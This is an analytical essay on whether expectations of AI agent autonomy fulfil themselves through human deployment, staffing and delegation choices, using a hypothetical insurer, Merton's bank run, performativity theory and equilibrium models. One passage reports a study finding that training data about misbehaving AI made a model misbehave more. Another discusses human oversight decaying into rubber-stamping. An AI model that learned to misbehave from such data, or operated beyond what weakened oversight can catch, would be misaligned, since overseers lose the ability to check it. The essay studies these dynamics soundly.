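# Can expectations of AI autonomy become self-fulfilling through deployment and delegation choices?

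## What would it mean for an expectation of AI autonomy to fulfil itself?

Many companies, governments and researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) systems to act increasingly on their own. Much of this expectation concerns AI agents, which are systems that receive a goal and use software tools to reach it. The expectation may be only a forecast, or it may help produce the expected autonomy by influencing what institutions build, whom they train and what they stop checking.

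The managers of a hypothetical insurance company are convinced that an AI agent will soon handle its claims. Training claims reviewers is slow and expensive, so the company stops training people for work it expects to disappear. Over the next two years, some experienced reviewers retire, and others leave because they see no future in the department. The company then has too few people who can make sense of disputed claims, so the managers have to let the agent decide most of them. Their forecast has come true because the company lost reviewers it had not trained anyone to replace, and the agent may be no better at judging claims than it was when the training stopped.

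The process described above works through human decisions. Expectations about AI can also fulfil themselves through training, because developers train models on data that includes text about AI. Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found that adding documents about misbehaving AI to a language model's training data made the model misbehave more. This effect doesn't depend on what managers believe and is a separate subject.

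### What an agent can do and what people let it do

The insurer's story makes sense only if delegated autonomy can vary independently of capability. Capability is what a system can do reliably when people let it try. Delegated autonomy is how much they let it do without their involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a design decision, since a developer can choose how much an agent does alone even when the model, tools and working environment stay the same. The essay sorts agents by the user's remaining role, and its five roles translate easily to a claims department.

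- **Operator.** The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request. A reviewer works through a claim and asks for a summary of the medical report.
- **Collaborator.** User and agent both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time. The reviewer assesses the injury and leaves the paperwork to the agent.
- **Consultant.** The agent leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences along the way. The reviewer can request changes but may have no means of taking over.
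- **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs a signature for something consequential, such as a large payment.
- **Observer.** The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can have a great deal if its task is simple and well bounded. The essay also proposes a test of how much human involvement an agent needs. Testers first run the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user gives approvals and rejections, then advice, then more active help, until the agent reaches that rate. The result is the least involvement the agent needs, and a company can provide more or less than that in practice. If the insurer's agent needs its user to act as a consultant but the user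 is only an observer, the insurer has given the agent more autonomy than its capability supports.

The essay defines autonomy by how developers *design* an agent to operate, but in the insurer's case nobody needs to redesign the agent. A reviewer who faces hundreds of approval requests a day is formally an approver but is in practice close to an observer. The essay lists "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of the approver role. An expectation can therefore raise delegated autonomy through staffing alone.

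### The bank run

The sociologist Robert K. Merton introduced the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and explained it with a parable set in 1932. A rumour spreads that the Last National Bank, which is in good health, is insolvent. Some depositors believe the rumour and queue to withdraw their savings. The queue alarms others, and the bank is ruined because it cannot pay everybody at once. By acting on the false belief that the bank was insolvent, the depositors made it insolvent.

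Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as, at first, "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way, and the new behaviour makes the false idea come true. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet cannot fulfil themselves, because believing them does not affect its orbit. A rumour that a bank is insolvent does not count either if the bank was already insolvent, because the rumour was true to begin with. One nervous depositor is also not enough to break a bank, and working out how many believers it takes would require a numerical model. Merton thought the aftermath was as damaging as the run, because the prophet can point to the actual course of events as proof of having been right from the start. He calls this a "reign of error". The insurer's managers can likewise point to what happened as proof that their forecast was right.

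A prediction can also cause its own failure. Merton mentions this only in a footnote, where he calls it a "suicidal prophecy"; the usual term now is "self-defeating prophecy". For example, a forecast that agents will soon decide claims unsupervised could lead a regulator to require human reviewers, which would make the forecast false.

An institution can cut the link between a belief and its consequences without arguing anyone out of the belief. Merton's remedy for bank runs, deposit insurance, works this way. Depositors who know that the state will repay them have no reason to run, whatever they hear about the bank. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the period around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after the United States introduced federal deposit insurance, the average was 28 a year. Congress passed other banking laws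 in the same years, so this before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall was due to the insurance.

### Why such prophecies are hard to catch

Merton's definition gives little detail about the steps between an expectation and its fulfilment. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) breaks the process into four elements.

1. Somebody treats the prediction as credible. The grounds need not be evidence. They can be the predictor's reputation, wishful thinking, or the fact that others already rely on it.
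2. Somebody employs the prediction, which is to say acts or plans on the strength of it.
3. The thing predicted is sensitive to that use, as a claims department is and a comet is not.
4. The predicted outcome comes about, and it does so because of how people used the prediction.

For the third element, it matters whether using a prediction changes the thing itself or only the way people measure it. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may set harder work, from which the pupil learns more, or may just mark the same essay more generously. Both kinds of change can happen at the insurer. It can lose its reviewers, or it can start to count every file that the agent closes as a claim successfully handled, which would improve the figures even if the decisions got no better.

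King and Mertens worry most that a prophecy of this kind ends up true, because people seldom investigate predictions that turn out true. In their thought experiment, two police captains receive forecasts of where crime will be high, and neither knows that a software fault has made the forecasts random. One sends extra officers to the predicted places. More officers record more crime, so the forecasts seem to work and her trust in them grows. The other keeps patrols at their usual strength and only rotates which officers go where. Her forecasts fail, and she starts to ask what is wrong with the system. King and Mertens call the first captain's situation one of "errors without error signals", because she had no sign that the forecasts were worthless.

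In their starker medical example, doctors predict that a patient in a coma has no prospect of a good recovery, so they withdraw life support and the patient dies. The death doesn't show whether the prognosis was correct. If the doctors come to trust their prognostic test more after a run of such cases, they are treating a lack of feedback as evidence that it works. An insurer that dissolves its review team loses feedback in a similar way, because it no longer has the people whose judgement would have exposed the agent's mistakes.

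Accountability suffers for a related reason. The people involved have usually made what King and Mertens call a process mistake, which is to treat something their own conduct influences as if it were independent of them. If asked to justify the outcome, the forecaster will say that forecasters only predict, and the manager will say that the company was only preparing for what was coming. Both are being fairly sincere, since neither intended the result.

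King and Mertens argue that if everybody involved knows a "prediction" will come true only because they are going to act on it, it has stopped being a prediction and become a step in carrying something out. This distinction matters for AI because some of the most prominent forecasts about agents come from companies that sell them. When such a company says that its agents will work unsupervised next year, its engineers may take this as a plan while its customers take it as a forecast, in which case it could be a self-fulfilling prophecy only for the customers.

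### When a description changes what it describes

Merton was concerned with beliefs that start out false. Sociologists of finance have used a wider notion, performativity, the idea that describing or modelling something can change it. The word comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that someone who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married, not reporting on a marriage. MacKenzie (2006), in *Is Economics Performative?*, applied the idea to economics, where calling the discipline performative means arguing that it affects the world as well as describing it.

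*Performativity* (Mäki, 2013) sets out MacKenzie's grades of performativity and then criticises them. Each grade has an example in options trading. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset later at a price fixed now.

*Generic* performativity means only that people in the economy use some piece of economics, as when a trader checks a mathematical model's price for an option before bidding. It becomes *effective* when that use affects economic processes. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, a history of the Chicago Board Options Exchange, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) found that economics helped restore the legitimacy that options had lost in the first half of the twentieth century and was crucial to creating exchanges for them.

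In *Barnesian* performativity, a stronger form named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using a model makes the economy more like the model. According to MacKenzie and Millo, markets changed in ways that made the assumptions of option pricing theory more accurate, and the theory did not succeed by discovering price patterns that already existed. Traders also used the theory to profit from price discrepancies, which would tend to remove them.

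The reverse is *counterperformativity*. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford reserve the term for cases where using a model itself creates conditions at odds with the model, which excludes ordinary failures. The familiar example is portfolio insurance, a 1980s technique that drew on option theory, in which funds sold as prices fell. In the crash of October 1987, that selling probably helped cause a sudden collapse of a kind the theory treats as almost impossible.

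The grades apply fairly easily to AI. Performativity is generic if managers merely quote a description of agents as autonomous workers, and effective if they shift a training budget because of it. It is Barnesian if agents then come to operate with less human involvement, as described. It is counterperformative if the company gives an agent the freedom that the description seems to justify, the agent makes expensive mistakes, and managers impose stricter approvals than before. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) treats Barnesian performativity as Merton's concept under a new name. This seems right for most purposes, although a Barnesian effect requires the world only to move closer to the description, not to match it.

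Mäki objects to this use of Austin's vocabulary because Austin's examples involve no cause and effect. Saying "I promise" is itself the promise, not a cause of it. Publishing a formula for option prices, by contrast, moves prices only if people learn the formula, believe it, build it into their routines and trade on it, and any of these causal steps can fail. The objection looks correct. Announcing that agents are autonomous therefore does not make them autonomous, and anyone who thinks the announcement mattered has to find the people who acted on it.

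Foss (2006), who had not yet read MacKenzie's book on the subject, passed on a blunter complaint in the blog post *Pomo Periscope VI*, that "counterperformativity" is an ad hoc label for predictions that failed. The complaint would be fair if every successful prediction counted as performativity and every failed one as counterperformativity, because no result could then count against the theory. The stricter definition avoids this problem, but it requires showing that the use of the model caused the prediction to fail.

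*MacKenzie's Engine* (Healy, 2006) discusses what MacKenzie calls the "crude claim" that any arbitrary formula could have worked. This is hard to believe, because a formula that priced options absurdly would have lost its users money, and they would have dropped it. *The modes of performativity* (Unal, Polillo and colleagues, 2025), a review of a literature of more than 6,700 publications that MacKenzie co-authored, lists conditions that a description has to meet before it takes hold. They include its credibility, the legitimacy of the people who put it forward and the receptiveness of those it affects. AI agents would also need a minimum level of capability, since an insurer cannot hand its claims to a system that cannot read them, however confident it is in the system. An expectation therefore has most room to influence delegation where the agent is good enough to be usable but not so good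 that organisations would delegate to it whatever they expected.

### Promises that turn into requirements

Option theory was finished mathematics when traders adopted it, but expectations about AI agents mostly concern things that do not exist yet, or not in the form people imagine. The closest body of work on such expectations is the sociology of expectations, which *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced as a field in its own right. The field starts from the idea that depictions of the future affect the present. In Nerlich's (2017) account, people who portray a future prompt actions, such as investments, that bring that future closer.

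Harro van Lente (1993) mainly argues in his doctoral thesis, *Promising technology*, that promises turn into requirements. The thesis includes a study of the worldwide race for high-definition television. In *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, Borup and Konrad (2004) describe a cycle that begins with a fairly vague picture of what a technology might do. The picture attracts interested parties, who translate it into more specific functions that the technology ought to have. Those functions justify a protected space, with funding and a research project, in which people can work towards them. Results come in, the promoters revise the promise, and the cycle starts again. The gap between promise and reality may shrink with each round, but not always.

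A software firm might promise an agent that settles insurance claims by itself. The promise could attract investors, draw in engineers who think the field has a future, and give the idea enough legitimacy for an insurer's board to discuss it seriously. If the board approved a programme, it would need a target, so someone might write into the plan that the agent will settle most claims without review within two years. The firm's hopeful claim would then have become a target, and a manager who missed it would have to explain why.

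Unlike the depositors in the bank run, who had to keep believing the rumour to stay in the queue, people can keep working towards a requirement they doubt. An engineer who privately thinks the target is foolish will still work towards it, and so will a department head who knows that competitors have announced the same thing. Belief may have been needed to start the process, which may then continue without it.

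Promises can also collapse. Borup and Konrad describe cycles of hype and disappointment in which expectations gain strength, then more or less suddenly lose their power to drive and coordinate people, and sometimes return later in much the same form. A successful promise also doesn't always create much that is new. In their account, nanotechnology was largely an umbrella term for research already under way in physics, chemistry and biochemistry. Some of that research would surely have gone ahead under its old names. Tracing a promise from a speech to a budget shows that it contributed to events, but not how much would have happened without it.

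### Would the outcome have differed without the belief?

This counterfactual test is hard to apply because the three situations that King and Mertens distinguish look alike from outside. In a *transformative* prophecy, the outcome would not have occurred without the prediction. In an *operative* one, the prediction brought the outcome about, but something else would have done so otherwise. They compare this to a careless bonfire that starts a forest fire shortly before lightning would have started one. A *self-securing* prediction would have produced the outcome if nothing else had, but the outcome occurs without it. Only the transformative kind passes the test and fits Merton's definition. Technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a largely fixed path to which society adapts, implies that prophecies of AI autonomy are operative at best.

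When people expected autonomy and autonomy came, there are at least three explanations in which the belief made no difference.

The belief may have been an accurate forecast. Perhaps the insurer's managers had seen the agent improve every few months and correctly judged how capable it would be in two years. The agent would then have taken over the claims even from a full department of well-trained reviewers, because it did the job better or more cheaply.

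A common cause could also produce both the expectation of AI autonomy and the autonomy itself. Suppose that reviewers' wages were rising fast. Managers would have a reason to automate review, and also a reason to read about automation and come to expect it. Expectation and outcome would then be correlated across companies even though neither caused the other.

The belief may instead have been a pretext. The company wanted to cut its training budget and cited AI because that sounded better than admitting it was short of money. It would have made the cut without any talk of AI. But the pretext can become a self-fulfilling prophecy if the board or the remaining reviewers believe it and act on it. King and Mertens allow for this case, in which a prediction made in bad faith comes true because other people treat it as honest.

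An experiment can separate these possibilities, as a famous one in education did. At the Oak School in the 1960s, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that a test had identified certain pupils as about to make remarkable intellectual gains. They had actually picked these pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, those pupils had gained significantly more in IQ than the rest. Because the selection was random, the teachers could not have been forecasting accurately, and nothing about the pupils could have caused both the prediction and the gain. King and Mertens point to a later review that warns against overstating the size of such effects.

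Companies' beliefs about AI are not randomly assigned, so the evidence on deployment will be weaker than evidence from a randomized experiment. Merton relied on a change over time. White trade unionists had excluded Black workers because they considered them strikebreakers. In industries where the unions later admitted Black workers, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared, which suggests that the exclusion had produced the strikebreaking. The equivalent for AI would be a company that changed its mind about agents while the technology stayed the same, or two companies that had access to the same agent but held different beliefs about its future. Such comparisons would be much stronger evidence than another example of a confident prediction that came true.

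The answer also depends on how precisely the outcome is described. Agents would probably have handled some insurance claims eventually whatever anyone believed, but a particular company might well not have reduced its reviewers to mere observers within two years unless people had expected it to. A belief can bring delegation forward by some years, or push it one role further than the agent's performance would justify, and a coarse description of the outcome will miss both effects.

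## When can a shared belief decide whether institutions delegate?

An insurer that stops training claims reviewers can make its forecast come true on its own. A belief shared across an industry can work differently, because each firm's best choice may depend on what it expects other firms to do. In *History versus Expectations*, Krugman (1991) asked whether an economy with several possible lasting states settles into one because of where it started or because of what people expect.

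The model, which Krugman first set out in a 1989 working paper, *History vs. Expectations*, has two sectors. In one, a worker earns the same whatever other people do. In the other, workers are more productive the more of them there are. If nobody works in that second sector, the first person to move there would take a pay cut, and so would anyone who left if everybody worked there. Both situations are therefore equilibria, which means that no one can gain by changing course alone.

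Delegation to AI agents has the same structure if dropping human review pays a firm more when other firms drop it too. Several things could link the firms' choices:

- Firms share tools. If most insurers let agents settle claims, software makers will design for unreviewed work and may stop maintaining the screens that reviewers use.
- Firms buy liability cover against their own mistakes, and underwriters may offer better terms for a common practice than for one company's experiment.
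- Customers form habits. People who get a decision in minutes elsewhere will find a two-week wait for a reviewer strange.
- Fewer people train as reviewers when fewer firms employ them, so a firm that wants to keep human review has a harder time hiring.

When some insurers lay off their reviewers, other insurers can hire them. This can make human review cheaper for a while, which gives those insurers less reason to delegate.

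### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a firm's net gain from dropping human review is

*q* − 10 + 6*x*

where *q* is the system's capability and *x* is the share of firms that it expects to drop review, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The 10 is what a firm gives up by losing its reviewers, and the 6 is the strength of the links between firms. All the firms are identical and choose at the same time.

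A shared belief decides whether firms delegate only when *q* is between 4 and 10. Below 4, a firm would lose by dropping review even if it expected every other firm to do so, so nobody delegates. Above 10, a firm would gain even if it expected to be the only one, so everybody delegates. At *q* = 7, the threshold is *x* = 0.5, meaning that a firm gains only if it expects more than half of the industry to drop review. If firms expect 60% to drop it, each would gain 0.6 by doing the same, so they all do. If they expect 40%, each would lose 0.6, so they all keep their reviewers, even though the agent is just as good.

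So a different belief about other firms would have changed the outcome if *q* is in the middle range, but not otherwise. Within that range, the outcome depends on a belief even in an industry where nobody talks about AI, because firms there expect others to carry on as before.

The middle range is wider when the links are stronger. If the coefficient were 1 instead of 6, beliefs would matter only between *q* = 9 and *q* = 10. The link could also be negative. If human review became a selling point once it was rare, the last term might be −6*x*. At *q* = 13, a firm that expected all others to drop review would then keep its own reviewers, so a shared expectation of full delegation would be self-defeating. In equilibrium, half the firms would drop review.

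Real firms also differ from one another. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how individual thresholds add up to mass behaviour. At a party where nobody is dancing, one person is willing to go first, a few will join a single dancer, others will join a small group, and soon most of the room is dancing. Firms could start delegating in the same way, without sharing any belief at the start. Large differences between firms can also remove the role of belief. If firms' individual costs of dropping review ranged evenly over more than 6 units, each value of *q* would lead to only one outcome.

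### The cost of going back

Now suppose a firm without reviewers has to pay 2 to rebuild its review team. It will do so only if going without reviewers costs it more than 2. Firms now drop review at a higher expected share than the one at which they bring it back.

| Capability (*q*) | Firms drop review if they expect this share of firms to go without it | Firms rebuild review if they expect this share to go without it |
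|---|---|---|
| 3 | No share is enough | Less than 5/6 |
| 7 | More than 1/2 | Less than 1/6 |
| 8.5 | More than 1/4 | No share is low enough |
| 11 | Any share | No share is low enough |

At *q* = 8.5, firms start delegating once they expect a quarter of the others to do so. If that expectation later falls to 0, each firm loses 1.5 by having no reviewers, but restoring them would cost 2, so it keeps delegating. A temporary rise in expectations has therefore changed the industry permanently. At *q* = 7, the loss would be 3, so firms would bring their reviewers back.

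The cost of reversal can also keep firms from correcting a mistake. No firm that knew *q* was 3 would drop review. But suppose every firm believed *q* was 11, dropped review and then learned the truth. Each would be losing only 1, because the links with other firms make up for most of the agent's weakness. Restoring review would cost 2, so each firm would continue without it.

Without a cost of reversal, a change in expectations can push the industry either way when *q* is between 4 and 10. With a cost of 2, it can do so only when *q* is between 4 and 8. The example holds both the cost and *q* fixed. In practice, the cost may grow as people lose the skill of reviewing, and investment may raise *q*.

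### History or expectations?

Real firms choose at different times, each when it can reorganise, and by then some share of the industry has already delegated. The traditional view, which Krugman traces to the economist Alfred Marshall, was that people drift towards whatever pays better now, so the starting point decides where everyone ends up. Krugman objected that people move gradually only if moving is costly, and that anyone facing a costly move will also care what it will pay later. That depends on where others go, which depends on what they expect.

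There can therefore be a range of starting points from which the economy could reach either state, depending on expectations. Krugman calls this range the overlap, and in the simplest version of the model it exists only if

*r*² < 4*βγ*

where *r* is the interest rate, which measures how heavily people discount the future, *β* is the strength of the links between their choices, and *γ* is the speed at which the economy adjusts. With *r* = 0.1 and *β* = 1, the overlap vanishes once *γ* is as low as 0.0025, and at high enough speeds it covers every starting point. History therefore decides if people care little about the future, if their choices barely affect one another, or if change is slow. The reason slow change matters is that pay then stays near its present level for a long time, whatever people expect. In the case of delegation, long software contracts would favour history, and an agent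 whose permissions a manager can change in an afternoon would favour expectations.

Banerjee and Wang (2026) apply this reasoning to generative AI in *The Reverse Big Push*. In their model, local service firms use AI either to support a full human team or to replace part of it. A full team earns more from each extra customer, but the firm has to pay it even when business is slow. Workers spend part of their wages locally, so if many firms cut their teams, local demand can fall until the remaining full teams no longer cover their cost and it makes sense to cut them too. The same town with the same AI can therefore end up either busy and well staffed or automated and poorer.

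Even when a model has two equilibria, beliefs may decide the outcome in only a narrow range of cases. Using figures loosely based on American professional services, Banerjee and Wang find that both outcomes are possible only when automation would replace between 35.9% and 39.2% of a team. Below that range, every firm keeps its full team, and above it, every firm automates. The range is 0.8 percentage points wide under their weakest assumptions about the links between firms and 7.9 points wide under their strongest. Falling wages make human teams cheaper, which shrinks the central range from 3.3 points to 1.2 in one calculation. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, and the model links firms only through local spending, so shared tools or insurance terms could widen the range.

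A deeper problem is that the illustrative example assumes everyone knows *q* and knows that it will not change. Suppose instead that *q* changes unpredictably, that everyone can observe it, and that it can go so low or so high that only one choice makes sense. Banerjee and Wang use earlier theorems to show that if switching is also free, firms can rationally follow only one rule, so a shared belief cannot independently decide whether they delegate. If firms can also reorganise almost instantly, they choose the option that would be better for someone who thought every value of *x* equally likely. In the example, they would delegate whenever *q* is above 7, so capability would determine the choice, but at a level well below what a firm would need to delegate alone.

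AI capability has mostly risen rather than drifted up and down. If everybody knew that *q* would pass 10 in three years, beliefs could change when firms delegated but not whether they eventually did. Currencies raise a similar question, because investors who expect a devaluation sell, and their selling can force one. In *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?* (1996), Krugman allows that expectations can play a role if a country's economic fundamentals are not certain to deteriorate. He also warns that a crisis that need not have happened is very hard to distinguish from one that reasonable worries about the future had made inevitable. Anyone who studies a past wave of delegation will have the same difficulty.

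### When rivals' choices make no difference

Firms can also reach an outcome none of them wanted without a self-fulfilling belief. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), a firm that automates a task saves *s*. The worker who loses the job spends less, which costs the industry *ℓ* in sales, but in a market of *N* firms the firm that automated bears only *ℓ*/*N* of that loss. It therefore automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, where *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder as it spreads to more tasks. If the firms could bind themselves to maximise their joint profit, they would choose the smaller share (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. With one set of illustrative values, firms in a very competitive market automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profit.

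Neither formula includes the rivals' automation rates. Rivals' choices affect a firm's profit but not its best choice, so a firm that changed its expectations about rivals would still automate just as much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas stress that communication could resolve a coordination failure but not this problem, and they propose a tax on automation instead. Hila likewise models people who accept AI output without checking it as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. In Hila's model, shared standards of knowledge decline as a result, though institutional norms could prevent this.

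An industry in this position can look just like one where a shared belief decided the outcome, since in both everyone expects delegation and delegates. The difference is whether a firm would keep its reviewers if it were sure that its rivals would keep theirs. If so, its belief about rivals matters, but if it would drop them anyway, the cause is costs and competition.

### Predictions that change their own data

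The expectation can also be a statistical model's output rather than a manager's belief. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, which makes default more likely. Machine learning normally assumes that a model does not affect the source of its data. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption and write D(*θ*) for the data that arise when people act on the predictions of model *θ*.

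A model *θ* is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average error on D(*θ*). Retraining it on data collected while it is in use will therefore produce the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if its error on the data it produces is no higher than any other model's error on the data that other model would produce. The definitions differ because stability compares every model on D(*θ*), rather than on the data each model would produce. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they already believe.

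Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose, for example, that the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. A prediction of 75% is stable, because the chance of heads is then 75%. But a prediction of about 83% has a lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though the true chance is then only about 77%. The exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by changing the outcome *steering*, as opposed to learning.

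"Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, and a model can predict well while doing harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that this can happen in medicine. Deploying a model can lead to worse treatment for a group of patients, and their worse outcomes do not reduce the model's predictive power.

An insurer's staffing forecast could become self-fulfilling. Suppose the insurer predicts that 5% of claims will need a human and hires just enough reviewers to handle them. The reviewers have no time for more, so they review 5%, and next quarter's figures match the forecast. A forecast of 15% might have been just as self-fulfilling and led to fewer wrong decisions, but the insurer could not learn this from its data.

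Stable points do not always exist. In the 1950s the economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that if an outcome between 0 and 1 responds to a published forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true once published. The conditions for machine learning are stricter. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the error measure is well behaved. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that in general a stable model may not exist, and that finding one can be computationally intractable even when it does. Choosing at random among several models avoids both problems. Expectations about delegation may therefore not always settle. A firm might swing between too much review and too little, each time correcting for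 the figures that its last policy produced.

### An experiment with false popularity

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested what happens when people are misled about what others have chosen. They built an online music market where 12,207 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each one, and download the ones they liked. After an initial period that established the songs' real popularity, the researchers reversed the ranking for some later participants, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. Others saw the true ranking for comparison.

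For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the inverted ranking as a whole did not last, partly because the very best songs eventually regained their popularity. The deception also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and led people to download fewer songs overall.

This is much better evidence than a model, because the researchers created the false belief and could compare the result with a market that had no such belief. The recovery of the very best songs also fits the illustrative example, where beliefs about other firms stop mattering once *q* is high enough. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, an article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, describes how such a recovery could happen. Many people choose whatever is popular, but a substantial number choose what is best. Their choices give others a reason to do the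 same, until the better option takes the lead.

Delegation might be harder to correct than the song list. Listeners could still reach a song at the bottom with one click and hear it in a few minutes. An industry that has dissolved its review teams has no similarly quick and easy way to try human review again. Recovery would depend on a few firms that kept their reviewers and could show that their decisions were better.

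### Does reality set the limit?

In *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics* (2008, published in *Organization Science* in 2009), Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss argue that theories have much less power to make themselves true than sociologists claim. They argue that theories shape the world mainly when they are true, or at least truer than the alternatives. On their account, traders adopted the Black-Scholes formula for option prices because it captured the value of options better than its rivals did. Economists also assumed for decades that people are all-knowing, but this did not make anyone all-knowing. Felin and Foss accept that false beliefs can fulfil themselves for a time, but they expect people to correct such beliefs as information arrives. They cite psychological research in which the effects of false expectations were small outside the laboratory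 and soon faded.

In their reply, *How and Why Theories Matter*, Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2009) agree that not every theory can fulfil itself but dispute the history. When the Black-Scholes formula first appeared, its prices differed widely from market prices, and critics called its assumptions unrealistic. But it had academic prestige and was easy to use, since traders had to discuss only one unknown quantity, while most rival formulas required at least three. The formula became more accurate after traders received printed price sheets and software based on it. Ferraro and colleagues conclude that a theory can fulfil itself only if people know it and can act on it, somebody changes working arrangements to fit it, and its supporters have the power to make those changes. They add that nobody has to be irrational for this to happen. If managers in an industry with few firms believe they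 face stiff competition, their best response is to produce as much as competitive firms would, and prices fall to the competitive level. Felin and Foss answered in *Performativity of Theory, Arbitrary Conventions, and Possible Worlds* that this view still neglects human nature and the limits of what is possible.

Felin and Foss are clearly right about the extremes. In the illustrative example, no firm delegates when *q* is below 4, whatever it believes about other firms. Their confidence that false beliefs get corrected is harder to accept for the middle range. Suppose that *q* is really 7, but every firm believes that it is 11 and drops review. Each firm then gains 3, because all the others have done the same. Its managers could not learn from its accounts that the agent is not good enough to justify delegating if no other firm did, and they would reasonably conclude that they had judged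 the agent correctly.

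## Would capability and competition bring autonomy anyway?

In the illustrative example, firms' beliefs about one another stop mattering once the agent's capability *q* passes 10. A technological determinist can accept the example and still think that beliefs matter little, because AI keeps improving and will eventually pass that point.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend an unusually bold version of this view. They call the choice between building agents that take over whole jobs and building tools that help people do those jobs a false one. They argue that full substitutes for human labour are so much more useful that somebody will build them, and that a developer can only decide whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the bottom of a valley whatever barriers people put in its way.

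The three founded Mechanize, a company working to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They have a commercial reason to persuade readers, so their examples need careful checking.

### Do inventions arrive whatever people believe?

Barnett and colleagues begin by claiming that people discover technologies rather than choose them. Each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. Once the earlier ones exist, the next tends to follow quickly, often in several places at once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues quote Merton, who also thought it was normal in science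 for several people to make the same discovery independently. They see the same pattern in AI. By their estimate, the computing power needed to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

Barnett and colleagues add that isolated societies arrive at similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' civilisation had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years, yet it had irrigation, cities laid out on grids, currency and officials who collected taxes. The researchers infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

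In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that the Aztecs are a poor example, because they put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians blame a lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago points out that people could have pushed carts and wheelbarrows. Builders also lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Drago has a product to promote too, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI to serve individual users rather than replace them.

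Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single person's belief was necessary, since Héroult would still have found the aluminium process if Hall had given up. It is much weaker evidence that a shared belief was unnecessary. Bell and Gray both presumably thought that sending speech along a wire was possible and worth the trouble, and two people can act on the same expectation without having met.

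The wheel also shows that people can have a technology without relying on it. Most of the historical evidence in the Mechanize essay is about what people can invent, which corresponds to capability. To show that delegated autonomy is also inevitable, Barnett and colleagues need to explain why people with capable agents will stop supervising them.

### Bans, vacuum cleaners and robots

Part of their reason is that bans fail when a technology gives its users a large advantage. They accept that governments have restricted nuclear energy, but say this was easy because coal, oil and gas do much the same job. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early 19th century did not stop smugglers from taking the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption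 in the 1990s collapsed within five years.

Barnett and colleagues argue that people cannot forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Countries have refrained from human cloning, but Barnett and colleagues do not count this as an exception, because cloning became feasible only about a generation ago and would take decades, if not centuries, to give anybody a meaningful competitive advantage.

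Drago objects that this is narrower than their original claim that technologies appear almost as soon as they become possible. He also thinks it can't be refuted, because any technology that people gave up can be said afterwards to have had no decisive advantage. This second objection is partly fair. The cloning argument does give a reason that could have been stated in advance, since a cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other. But Barnett and colleagues don't say how large or how quick an advantage has to be, so we can't tell beforehand whether an unsupervised claims agent would qualify.

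A determinist could fix this by making a testable prediction, such as that insurers without human review will take substantial market share from insurers that have it within five years of a given agent's release. If that didn't happen, the theory would have been wrong about that industry.

The nuclear example also supports the opposing view more than Barnett and colleagues allow. Several states have built nuclear weapons, but none has used one in war since 1945. A country can therefore acquire an overwhelming capability and still strictly limit its use.

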